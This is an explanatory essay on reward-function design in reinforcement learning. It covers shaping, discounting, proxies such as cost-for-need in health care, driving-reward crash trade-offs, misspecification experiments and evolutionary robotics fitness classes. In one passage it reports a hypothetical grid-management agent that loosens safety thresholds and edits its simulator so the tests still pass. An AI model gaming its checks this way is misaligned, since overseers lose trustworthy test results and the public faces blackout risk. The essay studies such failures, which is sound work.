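# Specifying the objective: how much task knowledge to build into a learning system, and how designers' biases enter with it

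## What a reward function is and where a designer's assumptions enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows and receives a number, its reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Programs have learned Go this way, robots have learned to walk, and developers now use it to train language models. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward, and whoever writes it builds in their view of what the task is and, often, how to do it.

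### A robot and a lamp

Suppose a robot has to cross a room and reach a lamp. The simplest reward is 1 when the robot arrives and 0 at every other moment. This reward is accurate, since the robot gets it only for reaching the lamp, but it is hard to learn from. A robot that starts by moving at random may wander for a very long time without reaching the lamp. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) explains that the algorithm has nothing to update on until the robot gets there, so the robot keeps wandering at random.

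So the designer also rewards the robot for being near the lamp. Almost every movement now changes the score, so the robot learns faster. But the designer has built in the assumption that nearer is better. This is false in a room with walls, where a robot can be pressed against a wall with the lamp just behind it, very near but making no progress toward reaching it.

The standard vocabulary fits this example. A state is the situation at one moment, here the robot's position. An action is a move available to the robot, say one square in some direction. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. If r_t is the reward at step t, counting from 0, then the return is the sum of all the rewards with later ones scaled down:

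return = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + … = Σ γ^t · r_t

Training aims for the highest average return. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, interprets it in two ways. It can work like interest, making rewards now worth more than rewards later. It can also mean that the process has a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of stopping at each step and giving no further reward.

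With the arrival reward and γ = 0.9, a robot that arrives on its tenth step has a return of about 0.39, and one that arrives on its twentieth has about 0.14. With γ = 1, both have a return of 1, so the designer has given the robot no incentive to arrive sooner. In an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) ask students why a maze robot shows no improvement when it earns 1 for escaping and there is no discount. A common remedy is to give the robot a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes.

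The task metric is the designer's measure of success, here whether the robot gets to the lamp. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on getting language models to design rewards, formally separates this metric from the reward. It defines a reward design problem as an environment, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm, and a "fitness function" that scores the finished policy. The arrival reward happens to match the task metric. It is a sparse reward, which comes only with the final result, so most steps or attempts receive nothing. A dense reward comes at many steps. If the designer keeps the arrival reward and adds another for nearness, the addition is a shaping reward.

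Distance is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants, in this case progress. Even arrival is usually a proxy, because a program has to count the robot as "there" once it comes within a set radius, and that is not quite the same as being able to reach the switch.

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tested a close equivalent of the lamp problem, with walls added. Their agent was a point in a two-dimensional maze with at most 50 steps per attempt. The sparse reward was 1 if the agent finished within a set radius of the goal and 0 otherwise. The distance reward was the same except that a failed attempt scored the negative of its final distance from the goal. With the distance reward, the agent learned to run up a corridor at the top of the maze and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. Two methods built for sparse rewards each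 reached it in one run of five. One treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever it ended, and the other adds a bonus for curiosity. The team's own method, which runs attempts in pairs and rewards each for finishing away from where the other finished, reached the goal in every run.

Trott and colleagues point out that the goal in that maze still had the highest score of any finishing position. The agent was stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the score worse. A search that continued through lower scores could have escaped.

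Rewarding nearness at every step can do more lasting damage, because it may change which policy is best. Suppose a robot stands against a wall, and the lamp is two squares away on the other side. The way round takes twelve steps: five along the wall, two across past its end, and five back to the lamp. Ignoring the wall, the robot's distance from the lamp rises from two squares to seven before it falls to zero. The reward at each step is minus that distance, except on arrival, when the robot receives 1 and the attempt ends. The returns are as follows.

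| Policy | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay against the wall for ever | −20 | −200 |
| Walk round to the lamp | about −30 | about −43 |

With γ = 0.99 the robot should walk round. With γ = 0.9 it should stay where it is, and a perfect learner would learn to do so. This makes sense on Dai's second reading, in which the process has a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step. The robot would then complete the detour less than a third of the time, and would be penalized for moving away in the meantime. The room, the lamp and the reward are the same in both columns. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which proposes a way to check a reward against a person's preferences, tests the reward and the discount factor as a pair for this sort of reason.

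### Judging whole runs and paying for single steps

People mostly judge outcomes, such as whether a robot's whole run was good or bad. A utility function expresses these judgments by giving each run a number. A reward function gives each step a number, and the return is their sum. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, do much of their analysis on whole runs because they find the consequences of a reward function easier to see there.

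*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the assumptions needed to get from a utility to a reward. It starts with preferences over histories (complete sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. Four classical conditions, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, guarantee that some utility function matches the preferences: any two options are comparable; the preferences contain no cycles; mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change their order; and for any option ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good. Given such a utility, a reward always exists, namely the change in utility at each step, but computing it may require the entire history.

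For a reward that depends on the latest step alone, a fifth condition has to hold. Putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which may depend on that step but on nothing else. In symbols, if step s comes before history h, then

u(s, then h) = r(s) + γ(s) · u(h)

with γ(s) between 0 and 1. This is a real restriction. Imagine a designer who wants the robot to touch the lamp exactly once, with utility 1 for one touch and 0 for none or two. A single touch with nothing after it gives r = 1. Two touches then give 1 + γ = 0, so γ would have to be −1, which the condition rules out. No reward on the latest step can express this goal unless the robot's observations include a count of earlier touches. The same condition also fixes the discount, so a designer who picks γ because training runs well with it has, perhaps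 without noticing, made a claim about what is worth having and when.

### "What you want achieved"

The best-known advice on designing rewards is Sutton and Barto's, that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess program should earn reward for winning and not for taking pieces or holding the centre, since otherwise it might find a way to take pieces at the cost of the game. They say in a footnote that a designer's knowledge of chess belongs in the initial policy or in the initial value function, which is the learner's first estimate of how much return to expect from each state.

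Designers often depart from the maxim. Most of the published rewards for self-driving cars that Knox and colleagues reviewed include hints about how to drive. One penalizes lane changes, which is sensible on an ordinary road but wrong when a pedestrian beside the lane is behaving unpredictably. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that even Sutton and Barto break their own rule elsewhere in the textbook, by adding a bonus to the reward to make an agent explore. The maxim is also too strict as a prohibition, because hints of a special form provably leave the best policy unchanged.

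The distinction between "what" and "how" can also be hard to apply. Sutton and Barto describe a robot arm that gets a reward of 1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty for jerky motion. The penalty is part of the "what" if the owner wants smooth motion for its own sake, but part of the "how" if the designer merely thinks that smooth arms drop fewer things. The formula is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the code why the penalty is there.

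### Two senses of "bias"

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, complain that shaping rewards end up "leaking biases towards how humans think a task should be done". The word "bias" can be misread here, because machine learning also uses it for something every learner needs.

An inductive bias is any assumption that makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, use Mitchell's 1980 definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Suppose the robot has reached the lamp from three corners of the room and now starts from the fourth. "Head for the lamp" and "keep the wall on your left" may both fit the three successes, so the robot needs something other than the data to choose between them. Hagendorff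 and Fabi (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, follow Mitchell in concluding that a learner without such assumptions could not generalise at all.

In everyday use, a bias is a slanted view, one that is mistaken or that suits some people and not others. From here on, "designer bias" means a belief or preference that the designer passes on to the system through the objective, and that may be wrong or not widely shared.

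A single reward term can be both an inductive bias and an error. Before the robot first reaches the lamp, every attempt gets zero arrival reward, whether it ended a few inches from the lamp or in the far corner, so all policies tried so far fit the evidence equally well. The reward for nearness acts as an inductive bias by breaking this tie with the designer's assumption that getting nearer to the lamp is progress toward reaching it. That assumption saves a lot of time in an open room, but the unchanged term becomes an error if a wall blocks the direct path.

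The need for some bias therefore does not justify any particular one. Waters and Honenberger point out that among the generalisations that fit the data, at least one always gets every new case wrong, and a learner biased towards it is arguably no better off than a learner with no bias. A bias should be judged by whether its assumption holds where the system will be used.

### The routes by which a designer's knowledge enters

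Hints are the most visible route, but a designer who gave up hints altogether would still have made a good many choices.

- Someone picks the target, meaning the task metric and the proxy for it. Shi and Knox suggest measuring a car's collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, and a slow scrape along a parked car might hardly register.
- Hints, or shaping rewards, carry beliefs about how to do the task. "Nearer is better" is one.
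- Weights and the discount settle trade-offs. If the robot earns reward for nearness and loses some for noise, someone decides how much noise a metre is worth. The discount decides how long a detour can be before it stops paying.
- The training environment limits which mistakes can show up. A nearness reward looks flawless to a designer who tests it only in open rooms. Booth and colleagues saw this happen in a small grid world where an agent has to drink before it can eat. One expert's reward gave the right behaviour with food and water in adjacent corners. With the two in opposite corners, the best policy under that reward was to stay hungry and keep drinking.
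- The learner has a starting state. A designer can begin with a robot that already walks towards bright objects, and this prior, meaning whatever the system assumes or is inclined to do before it has any data from the task, may decide what it ever gets to try. For language models the starting point is a base model, a model that has learned only to predict text and has had no training yet toward any further objective.
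- A designer who would rather infer the reward from people needs a model of the human. If someone always walks round the rug on the way to the lamp, she may want to keep the rug clean, or it may just be habit, and the program has to assume something about which. The same difficulty affects a reward model, which is a model that developers train on human or AI judgements to score outputs, so that its scores can serve as the reward.
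- Written criteria put the objective into words for another model to apply. "Reach the lamp promptly without disturbing anyone" sounds complete, but whoever drafts it has to decide what counts as disturbing, or else leave that to the model doing the grading.

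## Choosing what counts as success

Before adding any hints, a designer has to choose the quantity that training will increase. The goal itself is often hard to measure, so designers use a proxy. One well-documented failure of a proxy occurred in American health care. The program predicted a number and did not use reinforcement learning, but its developers faced the same choice.

### Cost in place of need

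Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointment slots. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who should be enrolled. Such software scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

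The software's target rested on two assumptions. Health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from a programme, so they could estimate patients' future need instead of the programme's effects, which are harder to estimate. The software then predicted future cost, on the assumption that cost reflects need.

The team had records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. It compared each patient's score with later diagnoses, test results and insurance claims. A score above the 97th percentile marked a patient for automatic enrolment, and a score above the 55th sent the case to the patient's doctor for a decision. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

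On average across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than white patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year), which helps explain the gap. The team attributes the small difference in cost to unequal access to care, which means the system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white one. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that more of the spending on Black patients went on events such as emergency visits for diabetes complications. A developer could easily miss all this, because cost looks like a good proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy.

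Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that completely removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new target might not remove the whole disparity. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, reports that the team's corrected algorithm was much fairer and also more accurate, but notes that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. Even a target that tracks illness more closely keeps the first assumption, that the sickest patients benefit most.

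Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that giving a program more information can make its score a worse measure of the real outcome when the program is trained on a poor proxy. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there detect a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. A program that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly rate that person as more likely to be arrested again. If courts read the score as a risk of offending, they will wrongly treat that person as the more likely of the two to offend.

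Their rule is to leave out a piece of information if, given everything else in the model, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. When the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, more information does help. To apply the rule, though, a designer needs to know how the information relates to the true outcome. Usually nobody has measured this, so the designer has to rely on a theory of how the proxy data came about.

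### The price of a crash

The health-care software had a single target, but driving has many, including progress, safety, comfort and obeying the law. A reward function has to combine them into one number, and the weights it gives them determine how much of one goal can be traded for another. Knox and colleagues calculated these trade-offs in published reward functions for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers, examined ten closely, and were able to do the calculation for nine of those ten.

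Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a toy version. If each stretch of progress earns 1 and a crash loses 1, a drive with four good stretches and a crash totals 3, against 0 for staying parked. Seven of the nine published rewards also score the drive that crashes above staying parked. Under Jianyu Chen's 2019 reward for a simulated roundabout, a car at its ideal speed earned 5 every tenth of a second and lost 10 for a collision, so it could make up the penalty for a crash in about a fifth of a second.

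The other two rewards put the outcomes in the right order: arriving, then staying parked, then crashing. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk the reward tolerates. Some mixture of arrivals and crashes must be exactly as good as staying parked. If p is the share of trips that arrive and G is the total reward for a trip, without discounting, then

G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

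A 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing an intersection gives −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a good crossing takes four seconds and that a parked car stays still until the 20-second time limit.

| Trip | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Stay parked | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |
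| Crash halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |

This gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835, which means roughly five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long and the crash happens halfway through one, so the car covers (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km, or about 0.11 km, per collision. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 110 metres scores the same as one that never sets off.

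A car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine rewards. One of the nine comes from a racing game, where road standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also had to guess some of the trip lengths, but better guesses would be unlikely to close so large a gap.

The obvious remedy is a larger penalty. By the same formula, Isele's reward would need a penalty of about 90,000 instead of 10 to require 1,000 km between collisions. Designers have a reason to avoid such large penalties, since a learner that crashes often at first may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In their view, the true penalty for a crash is part of the task and should not depend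 on how well the car currently drives.

Knox and colleagues also propose stating driving rewards in a currency. This would make the prices visible, but they would still be hard to set. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes a remark by Littman and colleagues that it is hard to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". Three years after Knox and colleagues' paper, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little attention to the design of driving rewards, and added that the right trade-offs vary with the region, the weather and the kind of road.

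### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Knox and colleagues analysed rewards without training agents on them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards. For each task they wrote a "true" reward, which served as the task metric, and at least one proxy. They trained the agent on the proxy and scored it on both. The proxies had three kinds of fault, which road traffic illustrates.

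- Wrong weights: the proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions. A planner who wants short commutes and low carbon emissions might give emissions too little weight.
- Wrong concept (Pan and colleagues call it "ontological"): the proxy measures something else in place of what the designer means, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- Wrong scope: the proxy covers only part of the system. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

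The team used four simulators. One had a few computer-controlled cars among simulated human drivers. Another simulated a COVID epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and the agent tightened or relaxed social distancing. The other two were an insulin-dosing task for type 1 diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. The agents' policies were neural networks, whose number of parameters the team varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

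| Task | Proxy | Fault | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Weights | No |
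| COVID | No political cost | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk in place of expense | Concept | Yes, gradually |

One sudden fall in performance occurred when the objective was average speed. A computer-controlled car had to merge onto a busy highway from a ramp. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake. But the average commute got longer because the stopped car never reached its destination.

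Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, and a wrong concept did harm in three of four. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense because an agent with the wrong weights still gets some reward for everything the designer wants.

Capability gains other than larger networks could also lower the true reward. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered it and left the proxy reward about the same. In Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm. Greater capability sometimes helped, as when larger networks trained with the penalty for shooting flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

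In most of these cases the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated, even where training on the proxy did harm. The exception was average speed at the merge, where the correlation was negative. A designer who checks that the proxy and the true reward rise together among ordinary policies therefore learns little about the unusual policies a stronger agent may find.

Whether two of the five failures count as failures also depends on whose goals define the true reward. In the COVID task, the larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored badly because Pan and colleagues had included in the true reward the political damage from strict rules at a time when the public sees little illness. Some health officials might call the same policy a success. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered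 the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. The true reward was based on the patient's expected bill, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so the safer treatment scored worse. Pan and colleagues took the position of a patient who struggles to pay, which made cost the goal and health the proxy, the reverse of Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital, where cost was a faulty proxy for health.

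### When a faulty proxy leads to catastrophe

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple formula for how a mostly sound proxy can mislead. Let q be the probability that people would really accept an output, and s a feature that earns reward without making the output any more acceptable. The reward is

r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

Suppose α is 0.8. An answer with q = 0.6 and s = 0 earns 0.48, while one with q = 0.5 and s = 1 earns 0.60. Training favours the worse answer, even though q has four-fifths of the weight.

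The loss in that example is small. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when such a loss becomes enormous. They assume that rewards depend only on outcomes, and that the agent knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for its proxy reward. In their example, a program manages the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes increase its reward, but they also increase the risk of a huge blackout.

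They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best result that can be expected from a policy chosen without knowing the environment or what the designer wants. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the result when a fully capable agent optimises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. They argue that this is usually far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

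Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences, in bits, that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/a) · D, where D = v·log₂(v/b) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

Here v is the safety threshold, b is the lower baseline plus half its standard deviation, and a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The idea is that any single safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy needs a list of about 1/a alternatives.

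The result depends on three strong assumptions: the designer fixes the reward in advance, what is attainable is unrelated to what the designer values, and knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The last is hard to accept, since people who dislike one blackout dislike most blackouts. A second theorem relaxes it by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound stays just as high, but their argument covers only the case where similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable.

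The size of the bound is also open to question. With v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which fits on a phone. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming that each outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the list needs millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and a long description does not make an outcome rare. The theorem proves that a perfect optimiser needs a great deal of information if safe outcomes are extremely rare and no particular outcome is likely to be attainable, but whether the real world meets those conditions is a matter of judgement.

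Their third theorem is more encouraging, showing that under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information beats the upper baseline if something limits how hard the agent optimises. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that smaller networks often did acceptably on faulty rewards. The theorem does not specify where a developer should set the limit. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens when developers train a system for a limited time and then freeze it, as is common.

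### The discount factor as a value judgement

The discount factor, γ, can reverse an agent's decisions even when the reward measures the right quantity and uses sensible weights, as it did for the robot against the wall. The length of a time step can also reverse them. Suppose a delivery robot can deliver one parcel 4 seconds from now or two parcels 14 seconds from now, after which the run ends. Each parcel earns a reward of 1.

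| Setting | One parcel, 4 seconds | Two parcels, 14 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, ten steps a second | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| γ = 0.999, ten steps a second | 0.96 | 1.74 |
| γ = 0.99, one step every two seconds | 0.98 | 1.86 |

With ten steps a second, the robot should take the single parcel if γ is 0.99 and wait for two if it is 0.999. In the last row, γ is 0.99 again but the steps are longer, and the robot should wait. Discounting applies once per step, so an agent's patience depends on both γ and the length of a step.

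The driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined discount future rewards at very different rates over time. Most used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, but their time steps ranged from 33 milliseconds to two seconds, so a future reward loses half its value every 2.3 seconds in one paper and every 2.3 minutes in another. Liang and colleagues' 2018 reward included a penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian, with γ = 0.9 and ten steps a second. Ten seconds before the collision, that penalty counts for less than 0.003. It grows as the collision gets closer, which gives the car a reason to brake but almost no reason to avoid situations where braking will come too late.

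Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their own calculations because they treat these discounts as aids to the learning algorithm, and a task with a definite end, such as a drive, is usually thought not to need them. But the trained policy still depends on γ. If discounting stands for a chance that the run stops at each step, then a γ of 0.99 at ten steps a second implies runs that last ten seconds on average, far too short for most journeys. If it stands for impatience, the designers should be able to explain why a pedestrian's safety matters so much less ten seconds from now.

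### Tasks that no reward per step can express

A designer who can choose both the reward and the discount still cannot specify some tasks, such as touching the lamp exactly once. Abel and colleagues consider rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In their setup, a designer knows what behaviour she wants and needs a reward that will produce it in an agent. She can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole runs. For each kind of description, they prove that there are tasks no such reward can express.

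For example, suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn and can leave the lamp in each one on or off. Alice wants exactly one lamp on and doesn't mind which. The robot observes only which room it is in. Its return is the reward for its action in the first room plus the discounted reward for its action in the second.

The returns of the two acceptable policies, on–off and off–on, together contain the reward for "on" and the reward for "off" in each room, once each. The returns of the two unacceptable policies, on–on and off–off, contain the same four terms. The two sums are therefore equal, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards and discount Alice chooses. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Another of their inexpressible tasks is to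 keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

As with the count of touches, Alice could solve her problem by letting the robot observe whether the other lamp is on. She could also use several separate rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of policies that each always take the same action in the same state, some collection of rewards characterises that set.

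Not every counterexample matters in practice. Bowling and colleagues discuss one in which the two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and few designers would care which scored higher. To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Real tasks are not random sets of policies, so the experiment cannot show how often designers run into the problem.

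Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm for small environments that the designer knows completely. It either finds a suitable reward for the task or reports that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. There may therefore be no single reward that a company can use for robots in many different buildings.

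## How much task knowledge an objective contains

Once a designer has decided what counts as success, the objective can describe how to achieve it in great detail or hardly at all. Researchers in evolutionary robotics have a scale for this level of detail. They breed controllers, the programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Each controller in a population, usually of 20 to 100, operates a robot for a trial period and gets a score from a "fitness function". An algorithm then copies the best scorers with random changes, often mixing two parents, to make the next generation. The fitness function serves the same purpose as a reward function, but the algorithm learns only from the score for the whole trial, not from single steps.

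*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) sorts the field's experiments into seven classes by how much the designer had to know about the solution beforehand. Nelson and his colleagues chose this measure because researchers in the field hope to produce robots for situations that nobody knows how to handle, where a formula that spells out the solution is no use. They count achieving a familiar task with much less prior knowledge as a real advance, but not halving the computing time for it.

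The scale is based on the distinction between behavioural terms, which score how the robot acts, and aggregate terms, which score what it has accomplished. For example, a designer who wants a robot to avoid obstacles could use a behavioural term that rewards it for turning whenever its front sensors detect something close. The robot then learns to turn in response, which the designer expects will keep it from hitting things.

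| Class | Prior knowledge | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Match with recorded correct responses |
| Behavioural | High | How the robot moves and reacts |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | A series of skills, each with its own formula |
| Tailored | Moderate | Progress on the task, often with behavioural terms added |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | One result, in harder and harder surroundings |
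| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Results against other evolving robots |
| Aggregate | Very low | The final result only |

### Scores that describe the solution

A training-data score rates a controller by how closely its outputs match a recorded set of correct responses. Researchers often record these responses by having a person steer the robot remotely. The set has to cover every situation that matters, and the robot cannot discover a method that the recordings don't contain. Nelson and colleagues remark that anyone who knows enough to compile such a set could write a conventional controller.

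A behavioural score consists entirely of terms for how the robot acts. In 1996 Floreano and Mondada evolved a small wheeled robot to drive round a looped maze without touching the walls. They scored each moment with

f = mean(v_l, v_r) · (1 − √|v_l − v_r|) · (1 − s)

where v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right wheels and s is the strongest reading from the robot's proximity sensors. The three factors reward speed, straight driving and keeping clear of walls. If speeds run from 0 to 1, a robot with both wheels at full speed and nothing nearby scores 1. If one wheel slows to half speed, the score drops to 0.22. The designer has to know that fast, straight driving in the open is a good way round the maze, and a robot that got round just as safely in sweeping curves, or close along one wall, would lose out. By the fiftieth generation, the best controller could drive round indefinitely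 without a collision.

Some behavioural scores leave the learning system almost nothing to discover. Jakobi's 1998 score for an eight-legged robot specified the right movement for each of four sensor conditions, such as backing away when the bumper touched something. Nelson and colleagues describe this as a system "programmed in a roundabout way" to reproduce a solution the designer already had.

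A functional incremental score first rewards a simple skill, then harder ones as the robots improve. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff used one in 1994 to get a robot with a camera to approach a triangle and avoid a rectangle. They rewarded distance from the wall opposite the target for 20 generations, closeness to a single target for the next 20, and closeness to the triangle and distance from the rectangle for the last 20. The designer has to know which skills the final behaviour needs and in what order. Selection removes controllers that do badly at any stage, even if they might have reached the same final behaviour by another path.

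### Scores that measure results

A tailored score includes at least one aggregate term, often alongside behavioural ones. For a light-seeking robot, a designer might reward arrival and add something for time spent facing the light, which assumes a clear path. A term for nearness to the light carries the same assumption as it did with the lamp. The assumption isn't always fatal. In 2005 Parker and Georgescu evolved a robot among obstacles that hid the light, using

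F = d_max² − d²

where d is the robot's final distance from the light and d_max is the largest dimension of the arena. The best controller found the light in all 15 trials on a real robot, whereas Trott and colleagues' agent got stuck with a similar distance reward. The score still works against a robot that is backing out of a dead end when time runs out, however sensible its route.

In the environmental incremental class, the formula stays the same while the environment gets harder. In 2000 Nakamura wanted a simulated robot to find a peg, pick it up and drop it outside the arena. The score was the time left over when the robot finished, F = t_max − t_finish. For the first 100 generations, each robot started with the peg in its gripper. For the next 400 the peg lay directly in front of it, and for the last 100 the robot started at a random position. The formula contains nothing about how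 to do the task, but the designer had to understand the task well enough to train its steps in reverse order. After a first stage spent holding the peg, a robot had little chance of learning to push it out of the arena without lifting it.

Nolfi had evolved almost the same behaviour in 1997 with a very elaborate scoring procedure that allowed only one overall solution, in which the robot wanders until it detects a peg, picks it up, goes to the edge and drops it. His controllers succeeded in over 90% of attempts, including on a real robot, while Nakamura's work was done only in simulation. Even so, the two studies show that a designer can take much of the task knowledge out of the scoring formula and still get the behaviour.

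Competitive scores measure how well a robot does against other evolving robots. The opponents improve, so the test gets harder even though the formula stays the same. The designer needs to know how to turn the task into a contest, and the formula rules out very few strategies. But a controller only has to beat the opponents it meets. When Nolfi and Floreano evolved predators and prey together in 1998, both became reasonably competent within 25 generations, and after that their performance rose and fell in cycles.

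In 2006 Nelson and Grant had teams of robots search a maze for each other's marker, and scored each controller over a tournament:

F = 1.5 · wins − 0.5 · draws − 1 · losses

This scoring builds in an attitude to risk, even though it rewards no particular way of searching. A controller that wins one game in five and loses the other four scores −2.5, the same as one that draws all five. A designer who disliked losing more would have chosen different numbers and might have produced more cautious robots.

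An aggregate score measures only whether, or how well, the robot completed the task. For walking, it can be as simple as distance travelled, F = d. Earon and colleagues used this formula in 2000 to evolve gaits for a six-legged robot on a treadmill, and had working gaits after 23 generations. Two years earlier, Gomi and Ide had evolved gaits for a legged robot with a score that multiplied terms for strides, motor current, balance and keeping its belly off the floor. Their robot took up to 50 generations. Because the robots were different, the generation counts don't show which score works faster, but the extra terms were evidently not essential for walking. In 2004 Chernova and Veloso evolved gaits for a robot dog using only average speed as the score, and it walked 20% faster than with the best hand-tuned settings.

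Even F = d, which scores only the distance travelled, can need a correction. Macinnes and Di Paolo evolved their robots' bodies as well as the controllers, and a tall robot can cover some distance just by falling over, so they let each robot settle before measuring. Nelson and colleagues note that this makes the score very slightly tailored, since the designers had foreseen a solution and excluded it.

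### The bootstrap problem

Success-only scores need little from the designer, but the field long dismissed them because of the bootstrap problem, in which every controller in the first generation scores zero and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a robot that must find scattered objects and carry them to a nest, with a score that counts the objects in the nest at the end. A random controller can't navigate, recognise an object or find its way back, so the whole first generation scores zero.

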